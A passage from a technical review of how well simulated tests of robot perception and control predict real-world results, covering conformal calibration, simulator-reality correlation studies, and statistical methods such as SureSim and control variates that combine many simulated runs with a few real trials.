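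The shifts in these tests were artificial, and a move from simulation to reality could be harder because the method responds only to uncertainty. If glare makes the pavement robot's model wrong but leaves its confidence at 0.9, the pseudo-labels look the same as before, so the threshold doesn't change. Calibrating on translated images restored the spacecraft's coverage for most targets. That approach also uses unlabelled photographs, but it keeps the true labels of the renders.

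Density-aware recalibration adjusts confidence scores according to how unfamiliar each input is. *Query2Uncertainty* applies it to 3D object detectors. An ordinary correction, such as temperature scaling, gets an extra term that depends on how dense the calibration data are near the input's features. The corrections were fitted and tuned on ordinary driving data, then tested on data with simulated weather and sensor faults.

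The method only slightly improved the confidence calibration of a detector that uses laser scans. Averaged over six kinds of fault, its calibration error (D-ECE) fell from 0.134 to 0.130 with temperature scaling and from 0.071 to 0.069 with isotonic regression. With isotonic regression, the error fell from 0.086 to 0.068 when the scanner had fewer beams but rose from 0.074 to 0.090 in snow. The method helped more with uncertainty about an object's position, where average calibration error fell by about a quarter. That error halved in snow but rose by about a sixth when the sensors were misaligned.

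Every real image might be far from the simulated images a detector was trained on. The method would then have to extrapolate the size of the correction, because no calibration example was that far from the rest. An engineer might still use the method to lower confidence on unusual inputs, but these results don't suggest that it could replace real labels.

### Labels that arrive during operation

Some robots learn soon after a prediction whether it was right. A legged robot finds out about the ground by stepping on it, and a car can compare its forecast of another car's position with where that car is a few seconds later. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, uses this feedback to correct later prediction sets. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, use a version that updates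 the threshold directly:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (miss − α).

Here "miss" is 1 if the last prediction set excluded the true value and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate, and η sets the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the threshold rises by 0.09 after a miss and falls by 0.01 after a hit, so it has no net change when one prediction in ten misses.

The guarantee needs no assumption about how the data change. Over T predictions, the threshold changes by a total of η × (number of misses − αT). If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't rise far above 1, because a threshold of 1 admits every score and no further misses occur to raise it. The number of misses therefore can't exceed αT by much. Huang and colleagues prove that the miss rate over T predictions is at most α + (1 + η)/(ηT). With the values above, that limit is 21% over 100 predictions and 11.1% over 1,000.

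Huang and colleagues tested this in a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. A network predicted how close the nearest vehicle would be three steps later, and they added the conformal threshold to that prediction as a safety margin. If the total was too high, a cautious policy took over from a fast one. They trained both policies at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, then allowed higher speeds. Each run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds.

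| Speeds allowed (m/s) | Fast policy alone | Switching between policies |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 33.6 seconds at 29.0 m/s | 38.7 seconds at 24.2 m/s |
| 20–40 | 19.4 seconds at 35.1 m/s | 37.8 seconds at 23.9 m/s |
| 20–50 | 13.3 seconds at 36.0 m/s | 34.9 seconds at 25.3 m/s |

Much of this gain comes from driving more slowly. A fairer comparison is with other ways of deciding when to switch, including ensembles and dropout. With speeds of up to 40 metres per second, the conformal version drove faster than all of them at the same collision rate. The researchers also trained policies that took the threshold as an input instead of following a fixed switching rule. These did worse, probably because the threshold was always small in training and the policies never learned how to respond to a large one.

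They then tried the switching rule on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, which followed three closed paths three times each. The robot estimated its position with a tracking camera that sometimes lost track at high speed. A network predicted the tracking error, and the robot slowed down when the prediction plus the conformal margin was too high. The robot generally ended closer to its starting point than when it used the prediction alone, but took slightly longer. On the hardest path, average coverage was above the 80% target, even at speeds outside the range used to train the network.

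This is good evidence that the update rule can run on hardware, although there were only nine runs per condition. The experiment does not test transfer from simulation, because the network was trained on the robot's own runs at a constant speed setting. The labels also required no manual work, because the camera's software reported when it lost tracking.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the misses may come in a row. Suppose the pavement robot enters harsh light after an easy stretch has lowered its threshold to zero. At 0.09 per miss, it may take 12 consecutive misses before the threshold passes 1 and the sets include every answer. At 20 frames per second and 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels almost a metre during those 12 frames, even if each label arrives immediately. As with the night frames, the sets can also miss a rare danger every time without pushing the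 average off target.

Many robots never receive such labels. Dolgov rules out adaptive conformal inference for spacecraft for this reason.

### Checking coverage with 50 labelled examples

A few dozen labelled real examples are enough to reveal a serious calibration failure. Suppose an engineer expects 90% coverage, tests 50 independent real images, and rejects the calibration if 10 or more prediction sets miss the truth. If coverage is 90%, about 5 sets will miss, and the chance of rejection is only 2.5%. If coverage has fallen to 66%, as it did for Chenni and colleagues on sunlamp, about 17 will miss, and the chance of rejection is 99%.

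Even the 25 photographs from Tango's actual mission could be useful in this way. Treating six or more misses as a warning would detect a fall in coverage to 66% about nine times in ten, with a 3% risk of a false alarm.

Small failures need more data. If coverage had fallen only to 85%, the test with 50 images would detect it about one time in five. To measure coverage near 90% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an engineer needs

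1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 385 examples.

Measuring it to within one point takes about 3,500.

Checking confidence scores takes more data than checking coverage, because an engineer has to check each level of confidence separately. Measuring accuracy to within 3 percentage points takes 385 predictions at a confidence of about 0.9 and almost 1,100 at about 0.5. A reliability diagram with ten bins can therefore require several thousand labelled predictions.

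### Recalibrating on 100

If the check fails, the engineer can set a new threshold from labelled real examples in the usual way. With 100 examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the 91st smallest score. Coverage is then at least 90%, averaged over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. Lindemann and colleagues give an upper bound on this average in their survey, which here is about 91%.

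The engineer has only one calibration set, and coverage varies from set to set around this average with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so about two times in three it is between 87% and 93%. Halving this spread takes about 400 examples in total. Only 9 examples are enough for the guarantee to hold on average, but the standard deviation is then 9 points.

An engineer who needs at least 90% coverage from a particular calibration set can choose a higher threshold. With 100 examples, using the 96th-lowest score instead of the 91st gives more than 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. Average coverage is then about 95%, so the prediction sets are wider than necessary. With 1,000 examples, the same confidence requires raising average coverage by less than two points. Testing the threshold requires separate examples, and confirming coverage to within 3 points would take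 another 385.

Recalibration restores coverage but does not improve the predictions. A hundred labelled photographs would be enough to estimate roughly how wide a cone Dolgov's network needs on sunlamp, but that cone would still be too wide for navigation.

### Correlated frames and missing conditions

All these numbers assume independent examples, and frames from one drive are not independent. If each drive contributes m frames, and r is the correlation between misses within a drive, then n frames are worth about

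n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With ten drives of 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 frames are worth about 48. An engineer would learn about as much from one frame from each of 48 drives, with far less labelling. In the search-and-rescue study, the interval for the change in calibration error was three times as wide when the researchers resampled whole images instead of patches. A patch was therefore worth about a ninth of an independent example.

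The examples also have to come from the conditions in which the robot will work. A hundred frames from a dry afternoon give no guarantee for a wet night, and new camera hardware or a new version of the model requires a new check. Random sampling over a whole season avoids this problem but yields few examples of rare conditions. If heavy rain makes up 5% of operation, 100 random frames include about five rainy ones. Coverage could be 50% in rain and 92% otherwise, and overall coverage would still be about 90%.

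The remedy is to collect rainy frames on purpose, for example 50 in rain and 50 in dry weather. Weighted conformal prediction works well here because both groups are real and weather records show how common rain is. The weights would be 0.1 for rainy frames and 1.9 for dry ones, making the 100 frames about as informative as 55 equally weighted ones. Weighting restores overall coverage but not coverage in rain. If the robot can tell when it is raining, the engineer can fix this by setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather. Coverage in each would then have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

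## Does passing a safety test in simulation predict the real result?

A pass in simulation is good evidence that a system has no major fault, but weak evidence that its real failure rate is below a given number. Simulation can also support claims that one system is safer than another or that one condition is harder than another, but its record on these is mixed. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly argue in their October 2026 review of driving tests that finding failures, comparing versions, deciding pass or fail and estimating risk each need different evidence. In the table, the simulator's error is the difference between the simulated and real failure rates.

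| Claim | What has to be true of the simulator |
|---|---|
| The system has no gross fault | A fault that ruins many real runs also ruins some simulated ones |
| System A is safer than system B | The error is about the same for both systems |
| One condition is harder than another | The error is about the same in both conditions |
| The real failure rate is below a number | The error is smaller than that number |

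### Ruling out gross faults

Suppose a fault makes the pavement robot hit something in at least one run in five. If the fault has the same effect in the simulator, the chance that 50 simulated runs all miss it is at most about one in 70,000. The simulator doesn't have to match reality exactly, either. Fifty runs without a failure put the simulated failure rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence. If the total variation distance between simulated and real outcomes is at most 0.05, the real rate is below 10.8% with the same confidence, which is still well under one in five.

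Simulation is good for finding faults in how a system's parts work together. In *Exiting the Simulation*, a survey of driving simulation, Chakra (2022) notes that flaws in complex automated vehicles routinely occur where subsystems meet. For example, a steering command with the wrong sign would send a simulated car off the road within seconds.

A simulator cannot reveal faults in parts it leaves out, such as a loose camera mount. Lambertenghi and colleagues give the example that testing a planner with perfect detections does not show how it would handle realistic perception errors. A pass in one difficult test is also weaker evidence than a long clean record. In *Mind the Gap!*, the small real car failed in 25 of the 86 corrupted-image conditions that its simulated version had passed.

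### Comparing two systems

A simulator can be badly wrong about every system and still rank them correctly. As *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) explains, ranking two systems depends on the difference between the simulator's errors on each. Suppose robot A collides in 1% of simulated runs and robot B in 2%. If the simulator understates both rates by 3 percentage points, the real rates are 4% and 5%, so the simulated order is right. If it understates A's rate by 3 points and B's by 1, the real rates are 4% and 3%, so the simulated order is wrong.

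Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured how well navigation models' scores in a simulator predict their scores in reality. They scanned a laboratory room with three arrangements of obstacles, then tested nine models on the same routes in the scan and in the room, 810 runs in total. Their sim-versus-real correlation coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the models' simulated and real scores. It is 1 when real scores plotted against simulated scores lie on a rising straight line, and about 0 when the two have no linear relation.

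When the simulator used the settings from a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Almost every model nearly always succeeded in simulation, but real success rates varied widely. The correlation was 0.60 for a score that rewards short routes as well as success, and the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

One cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, while the real robot stopped on contact. Some models had learned to take shortcuts by sliding. Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off in the simulator and searched for the best level of random motor error. The correlation rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the route score, and the number of reversed pairs fell to five.

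*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) made similar comparisons for robot arms. Its simulator, SIMPLER, places simulated arms and objects in front of photographs of the real scene, with colours and textures matched to the real ones. The paper also introduced a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, MMRV takes the largest gap in real performance between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these gaps over all policies. Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 50% of real runs. Swapping the first two gives an MMRV of (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.07, while swapping the last two gives 0.2. SIMPLER's average MMRV was 0.056, so its ranking errors mostly involved policies with similar real performance.

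In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed whole scenes in 3D from short videos, which also let them simulate cameras mounted on a robot's wrist. They compared four policies in six pairs of real and simulated environments. Another approach replaces the physics simulator with a learned world model, a network that generates the images a robot would see after each action. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested a world model on six policies, using the same 90 sessions for each.

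| Study | Type of simulation | Policies | Correlation with real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues, competition settings | Scanned room | 9 | 0.18 (success), 0.60 (route score) |
| Kadian and colleagues, tuned settings | Scanned room | 9 | 0.84 (success), 0.88 (route score) |
| Li, Hsu and colleagues | Simulated objects on photographs | 6 | 0.92 |
| Jain and colleagues | Reconstructed scenes | 4 | 0.90 (lowest environment 0.81) |
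| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Learned world model | 6 | 0.98 |

The world model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* had the highest correlation and an MMRV of only 0.002, but its test was easier in one respect, because the model received each policy's sequence of actions along with the first image and the policies did not have to react to generated images. In *RoboWorld* (2026), eight policies did react to a world model's images, and their ranking still closely matched a real-world leaderboard. The match improved with more trials. Jain and colleagues, however, tested an open-source world model that clearly misranked policies, with an MMRV of 0.22, and often generated implausible images when the robot touched objects.

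Simulated results seem to predict real ones much better when the simulated task closely matches the real one. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.48 between scores on a general simulated benchmark and real results, so models that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse on robots. When the researchers simulated the real set-up instead, the correlation was 0.90. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated results and 752 real trials of picking up objects. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

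### What a high correlation can hide

Most of these correlations come from a few policies. With six policies, a measured correlation of 0.92 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.45 and 0.99.

The correlation also depends on how much the policies' real success rates vary. Suppose a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and are unrelated to how good each policy is. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the expected correlation is about 0.99. If they have a standard deviation of 3 points, it is about 0.51, although the simulator is equally accurate. The six policies in the SIMPLER study included one from the beginning of its training, which almost any test could identify as poor, whereas a developer usually has to choose between two good versions.

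Even a high correlation across many candidates doesn't ensure that the best one ranks first. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies in two world models and compared the results with those from a conventional simulator. One world model's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the simulator's results, but they were too low for the three strongest policies. Those policies succeeded in 79%, 82% and 85% of the simulator's runs, while the estimates were 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, so the best policy ranked last of the three.

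If every system passes a test, the test may be too easy to separate good systems from bad ones. Jain and colleagues found that nearly all their policies succeeded in 90% to 95% of runs on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, although the policies' performance in the real world ranged from poor to good.

### Tuning until the results agree

Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 simulator settings and reported the improved correlation using the same nine models, which inflates the correlation. If 22 unrelated simulators gave nine models random scores, the best of them would typically have a correlation of about 0.6 with the real results. The inflation was probably smaller here because the 22 settings had much in common. There was also a good physical reason to turn sliding off. But the chosen settings also removed random motor error, which real motors have. The researchers suggest that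 their model of motor error was unrealistic. Testing the chosen settings on new models in a different room would have given a fairer estimate.

SIMPLER shows why such a check is needed. Its correlation with real results was 0.92 for the policies of 2024, but Jain and colleagues report that it no longer correlates strongly for more recent ones. Before testing policies with their own method, they briefly trained each one on about 350 simulated demonstrations, because without this step the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. Too much of this training lowered the correlation again, so the amount has to be tuned. The demonstrations came from different scenes and tasks than the tests, which is a sensible precaution, but the simulator still tests a slightly altered copy of each policy.

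Developers can also tune the system until it passes. Suppose the pavement robot fails 50 of 1,000 simulated scenarios, and engineers fix each failure with a special rule. The robot now passes all 1,000, but it might still fail 40 of 1,000 new simulated scenarios. Passing the original test therefore no longer gives a valid upper limit on the failure rate, even in simulation. Reinforcement learning can do this tuning automatically, as when the navigation models learned to slide along walls.

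Tuning on a fixed set of tests can also make a poor simulator look accurate. Suppose engineers improve a robot until it passes 98% of the scenarios in simulation and 98% on a real test course, but the failures in the two settings are unrelated. The results agree in 0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 96% of scenarios, even though the simulated results don't help predict which real runs will fail. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for studies to report all four combinations of simulated and real passes and failures, and to keep evaluation data separate from the data used to train the system or calibrate the simulator.

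### Comparing conditions

A simulator can show which conditions are hard for a robot if it represents them all about equally well. Li, Hsu and colleagues tested this by changing the background, lighting, table texture, camera position and surrounding objects for two robot policies. Camera position and table texture mattered most in both simulation and reality, while lighting and extra objects mattered little. New plain table colours lowered success by 2% in simulation and 4% in reality, and new patterned tables lowered it by 24% and 25%.

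The researchers also used the simulator to predict which policies would be more sensitive to changes in the real arm's appearance. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base was very sensitive to the arm's texture, with a success rate of 0% with the original texture and 29% with one of the matched textures. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in several kinds of gift paper, Octo-Base was again more sensitive than RT-1-X. This is stronger evidence than a correlation fitted to existing results, though it covers only one kind of change.

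In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) examined how object detectors handle a car partly hidden behind another. They used an image generator to produce street scenes with two cars, and found that the detector that scored best on a standard set of photographs was not the best on these scenes. As a check, they compared the effect of occlusion in generated and real images and found an average rank correlation of 0.91.

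That correlation is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems. No dataset of real scenes matched the generated ones, so the 600 real images were composites, made by pasting one photographed car over another. They had six backgrounds and showed cars only from the side. Boreiko and colleagues also averaged the correlation over degrees of occlusion, so it probably measures whether the detectors rank in the same order on simulated and real images at each degree, not whether the same degrees are hardest in both.

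Comparing conditions in a simulator can be less reliable than comparing systems, because the simulator may represent some conditions much better than others. Two systems tested in the same simulated rain face the same rendering flaws, but a system tested in rain and then in sunshine faces different flaws in each. In the small-car tests in *Mind the Gap!*, image noise ranked second among five kinds of corruption by failure rate in the simulator, but fourth on the real track.

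### Ten thousand runs without a failure

If a system has no failures in *n* independent simulated runs, its simulated failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A claim about the real rate must also allow for the distance between simulation and reality. The table assumes this distance, measured as total variation, is at most 0.05.

| Simulated runs, all without failure | Limit on simulated failure rate | Limit on real failure rate |
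|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5.03% |
| 1,010,000 | 0.0003% | 5.0003% |

After 10,000 simulated runs, a million more barely change the limit on the real failure rate, because nearly all of that limit comes from the assumed distance between simulator and reality. An engineer could get a slightly lower limit, 4.95%, from just 59 real runs with no failures, without assuming anything about the simulator. To support a real failure rate below 0.1%, the distance would have to be below 0.001.

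Lambertenghi and colleagues also note that repeated simulation reduces sampling uncertainty but leaves systematic modelling errors in place. Using several simulators doesn't solve this, since they may share the same errors. Even a perfect simulator would give the wrong failure rate if testers chose scenarios for their difficulty, because the share of failures would then depend on that choice rather than on how often such scenarios occur on the road.

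Simulated success rates can correlate strongly with the rates they are meant to predict and still differ from them. In SIMPLER's drawer tests, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 14 percentage points even with the best visual matching. The better world model in *PrimeSim* ranked all eight policies exactly as the conventional simulator did, but its success rates were off by 2.8 points on average and by up to 7. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports the same pattern with soft objects. When the task was packing a toy, simulated and real success peaked at the same point in training and then fell, but in other cases the success rates differed.

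The policies in these studies also fail far more often than a safe vehicle would. Those in *PrimeSim* failed in 15% to 71% of runs in the conventional simulator. Jain and colleagues ran each policy 20 times in each real environment, and a policy that fails once in 1,000 runs would have a 98% chance of not failing in any of those 20. A simulator that predicts common failures may not predict rare ones, which can have different causes.

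Driving studies offer little direct evidence on this question. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 132 compared simulation directly with reality, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported pass or disengagement rates. Most measured other things, such as how well a detector works or how closely a simulated car follows a real path. Differences in these measures may not change a test's result. Better image quality may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, but a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure when the car barely has room to brake.

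### Does simulation err on the safe side?

The distance between simulation and reality would not matter if simulated tests were always harder than real ones. The real failure rate would then be no higher than the simulated one, so 10,000 simulated runs without a failure would support an upper limit of 0.03% on the real failure rate. One argument that simulated tests are harder is that detectors do worse on synthetic scenes than on real ones, so a car that copes with synthetic scenes should do at least as well on the road.

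Passing a safety test in simulation can predict the real result for detectors trained on photographs, because rendered images are unfamiliar to them. It often fails to do so for models trained in the simulator, because they are unfamiliar with real images. For example, the FCOS detector trained on Sim10k and Dolgov's pose networks trained on rendered spacecraft both did much worse on photographs.

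The navigation study shows the same problem in closed loop. All nine models had trained in simulation. With the competition settings, eight had a higher route score in the simulator than in the real room, and the average was 0.67 in simulation and 0.57 in reality. After the researchers tuned the simulator, the average simulated score fell to 0.52, and only one model still scored higher there than in reality. The models and the room were the same, so the simulator's settings determined whether it was too easy or too hard.

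World models can also overestimate or underestimate a policy's success. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two of them with real robots, and both tended to make the tasks easier. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing world models sometimes showed a failed grasp as a success. On the straight line fitted to their results, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 18% of the time, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91% of the time. *GroundedDream* (2026) also found that two world models overestimated success most for weaker policies, the most important ones for a safety test to catch. By contrast, the weaker world model in *PrimeSim* underestimated the success of strong policies. These last three studies used a conventional simulator as the reference, so they show how world models err but not how far the models' results are from reality.

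A system may do better in simulation than in reality even if its detector does worse. Chakra notes that small perception errors can lead to catastrophic failures in planning and control. The consequences of these errors also depend on how other road users behave. Suppose the pavement robot misses 20% of simulated pedestrians and 10% of real ones. If 95% of the simulated pedestrians it misses step aside, it hits 1% of all simulated pedestrians in its path. If only 60% of the real ones it misses do, it hits 4% of real pedestrians, even though its detector misses pedestrians half as often.

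## How can simulation and a few real trials be combined into a valid estimate?

Engineers can use simulated runs to make an estimate of real performance more precise, and real trials to keep it valid. The real trials have to be a random sample of the conditions in which the robot will work. The result is usually a performance certificate, an interval that contains the true average performance with a stated probability, such as 95%. The methods differ mainly in what they assume about the simulator and what goes wrong when the assumption is false.

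### Thirty real trials

Suppose the pavement robot completes 21 of 30 real deliveries, a success rate of 70%. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score between 0 and 1, gives a 95% interval that extends on each side of the average by

√(ln(2 / 0.05) / (2n)),

where n is the number of trials. For 30 trials this is 0.25, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. Halving the interval takes four times as many trials, and narrowing it to plus or minus 5 points takes about 740.

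Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide interval because it allows for the widest possible spread of scores. For pass-or-fail trials, the exact binomial interval is narrower, from 51% to 85%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, gives similar margins of about plus or minus 30 percentage points for 10 trials and 10 points for 100 trials when the success rate is near 50%. Most studies report results from only 20 to 40 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025).

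### Assuming a limit on the gap

In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) calculate limits on real performance from simulated runs alone. If a robot fails in k of n simulated runs, their upper limit on its failure rate is the highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of k or fewer failures in n runs. The basic version assumes that the simulator reproduces reality exactly, which they concede is never true.

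Ignoring the gap between simulation and reality can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the pavement robot fails in 10% of simulated runs and 15% of real ones. A 95% upper limit computed from 100 simulated runs is at or above the real failure rate only 68% of the time. With 1,000 runs it almost never is, because extra simulation moves the limit closer to the simulated rate of 10%.

Vincent and colleagues therefore offer a second version, in which the engineer assumes a limit on how much higher the real failure rate can be than the simulated one and adds that limit to the result. If the limit is 5 points, the guarantee holds again in this example. But the certified failure rate can then never be below 5%, which is why 10,000 simulated runs without a failure supported such a weak claim about real runs. The guarantee fails if the true difference is larger than the assumed limit.

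The researchers tested this only in simulators, imitating a gap by changing how much the robot's starting position varied. The limits held whenever the gap was no larger than assumed. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the assumed gap may be hard. An engineer could use the simulation lemma to derive it from the differences between the simulator and reality in single steps, but small differences accumulate over a run. The gap can also be very large. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a puck-pushing policy trained in simulation and transferred directly to a real robot failed in all six trials.

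Vincent and colleagues also warn about choosing between versions of a system. If a developer calculates a 95% limit for each of 20 equally good versions and reports the lowest, that limit holds only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. To restore 95% confidence in the reported limit, the developer would need to calculate each of the 20 limits at about 99.7% confidence. The same problem arises with any method in this section if developers test many versions and publish only the best result.

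### Correcting simulation with paired trials

SureSim, the method of Badithela and colleagues, measures the gap instead of assuming a limit on it. It adapts prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. It works as follows:

1. Draw many test conditions at random from those the robot will face, and simulate all of them.
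2. Choose some of these conditions at random and run real trials in them. Each is a paired trial, with one simulated and one real outcome.
3. In each pair, subtract the simulated score from the real one.
4. Add the average difference to the average simulated score.

Suppose the pavement robot succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated deliveries. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 43 times in simulation (86%) and 37 times in reality (74%). The real success rate is 12 percentage points lower in these pairs, so the estimate is 80% − 12% = 68%. This is lower than the 74% from the real trials alone because the 50 conditions were easier than average in simulation.

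The simulator can be too optimistic without biasing this estimate, since the average difference corrects for it. The precision depends on how much the difference varies from one trial to the next. Suppose the true success rates are 70% in reality and 80% in simulation, and there are 50 pairs. With real trials alone, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065. With pairing, it is

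√((d − 0.10²) / 50),

where d is the share of trials in which the simulated and real outcomes disagree. The table assumes so many simulated runs that their own chance error is negligible.

| Trials that disagree | Standard error | Real trials needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the least possible) | 0.042 | 117 |
| 12% | 0.047 | 95 |
| 20% | 0.062 | 55 |
| 22% | 0.065 | 50 |
| 38% (unrelated outcomes) | 0.086 | 28 |

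When simulated and real outcomes disagree in 20% of pairs, adding the simulations improves precision about as much as running five more real trials. Above 22%, the paired estimate is less precise than one from the real trials alone.

A simulator can match the real robot's average success rate and still be useless for pairing simulated trials with real ones, if it fails in different trials. The high correlations between simulated and real success rates do not rule this out. For example, the correlation of 0.98 in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* was computed from averages for six policies, not from the outcomes of individual trials.

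### What SureSim saved on a real arm

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a real robot arm with about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from one photograph and recreated the rest of the set-up in a simulator. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the test measured how well it handled other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose model they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Each test used 60 pairs and either 700 or about 2,100 additional simulated evaluations.

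Scores ranged from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success). The table shows how much the scores varied and how many real trials SureSim saved compared with a 90% interval from real trials alone.

| Test | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
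| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato policy, the interval's total width fell by 14%, from 0.187 to 0.16. The drop in variance alone would suggest a 28% reduction. Some of that gain is lost because a guarantee that holds for small samples has to allow for the full range of possible values, which is −1 to 1 for a difference but only 0 to 1 for a score.

The last row matters most for safety. On the three easier positions, π0 had an average real score of 0.98, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict. The scores of a system good enough to deploy will often vary this little, and simulation then helps only if it reproduces the few remaining failures in the same trials.

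To get even moderate correlations, the researchers used the same random seed for the real and simulated runs in each pair, and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions for each real one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) has since used a version of the method to test fine manipulation.

A poor simulator widens the SureSim interval but doesn't invalidate it. The interval becomes invalid if conditions in the pairs differ from those in the additional simulated runs. The experiments came close to this problem because the additional objects came from a public collection of 3D models, not from the 120 real objects. In the test with four starting positions, π0's average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the additional ones. If the additional objects were harder, the estimate for the original 120 would be about 0.78, although the average real score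 was about 0.83. More simulation would only narrow the interval around the lower figure.

### Scaling the correction

SureSim gives the simulated scores full weight even when they predict little. The method of control variates multiplies them by a factor β chosen to suit their predictive value:

estimate = average real score + β × (average simulated score overall − average simulated score in the pairs).

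SureSim's estimate is the case β = 1. As *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) explains, the best β reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²) times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the estimate and the correction. With plenty of simulated runs, ρ is the correlation between paired real and simulated outcomes. In the delivery example with 20% disagreement, ρ is 0.49 and the standard error falls to 0.056, versus 0.062 for SureSim. If the real and simulated outcomes are unrelated, the best β is zero and the standard error stays at 0.065, whereas SureSim's rises to 0.086.

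*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to real driving. Its simulator reconstructs recorded street scenes, so each real drive has a simulated counterpart. For the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, 138 pairs and 781 additional simulated runs reduced the estimate's variance by 82.9%. Without simulation, the same precision would have taken 807 real drives. The correlation within pairs was above 0.9, probably in part because the recorded scene largely determines how close other vehicles are. Whether a collision happens may be much harder to reproduce.

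The method helped far less with a four-legged robot that followed speed commands. The correlation between simulated and real tracking errors was 0.07, so 200 pairs and 400 additional simulated runs reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to train a network that predicts the real error from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 pairs are then as informative as 200 real trials. Including the 50 training pairs, the method needs 195 real trials, five fewer than without simulation.

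The control-variate intervals are also less secure than SureSim's. Engineers have to estimate the variance from the same few pairs, and if the estimate is too low, the interval is too narrow. Badithela and colleagues checked this by using one version of a simulator in place of reality, which let them estimate the true average from 400 held-out runs, though with slight uncertainty. They found that coverage could fall as they added more simulated runs.

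### Replacing the pairs with a learned prediction

Pairing is often impossible. An engineer may not know exactly where an object stood in a real trial, or may have simulated results only for an older version of the robot's software. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to predict the real score from information available before the trial, such as a photograph of the starting scene. It averages the network's predictions over many real scenes in which no trial took place, then adds the network's average error on the real trials.

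The network can learn from simulation, other countries or older software, and its mistakes will not bias the estimate if two conditions hold. First, the network must not have trained on the trials used to measure its error, so the researchers split the trials into groups and measure the error on each group with a network trained on the others. Second, the photographed scenes and the trials must come from the conditions in which the robot will be used. If the photographs show tidier scenes than the robot will encounter, the estimate will be too high, however many photographs there are.

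A test with a real block-stacking robot arm used 100 real trials, 200 photographs of starting scenes and 5,000 simulated runs of a different policy. The network made the estimate more precise in every configuration tested. For driving software trained and tested in the United States, using past US results reduced the variance of an estimate for Germany by 15% to 20%.

The largest reduction in variance, 38.4%, came from using results for five earlier versions of a driving policy to evaluate a sixth, with a detailed simulation in place of real driving. That reduction makes the interval only about 22% narrower. The intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, so their coverage isn't guaranteed after only 30 trials.

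### Betting on real outcomes

A method from 2026 needs neither pairs nor a limit on the gap. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, first used simulators to place imaginary bets on real robot trials, which gave a single estimate of performance. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combined the bets with intervals that stay valid however often a tester checks them. The full method is in Chen and Weng (2026), *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*:

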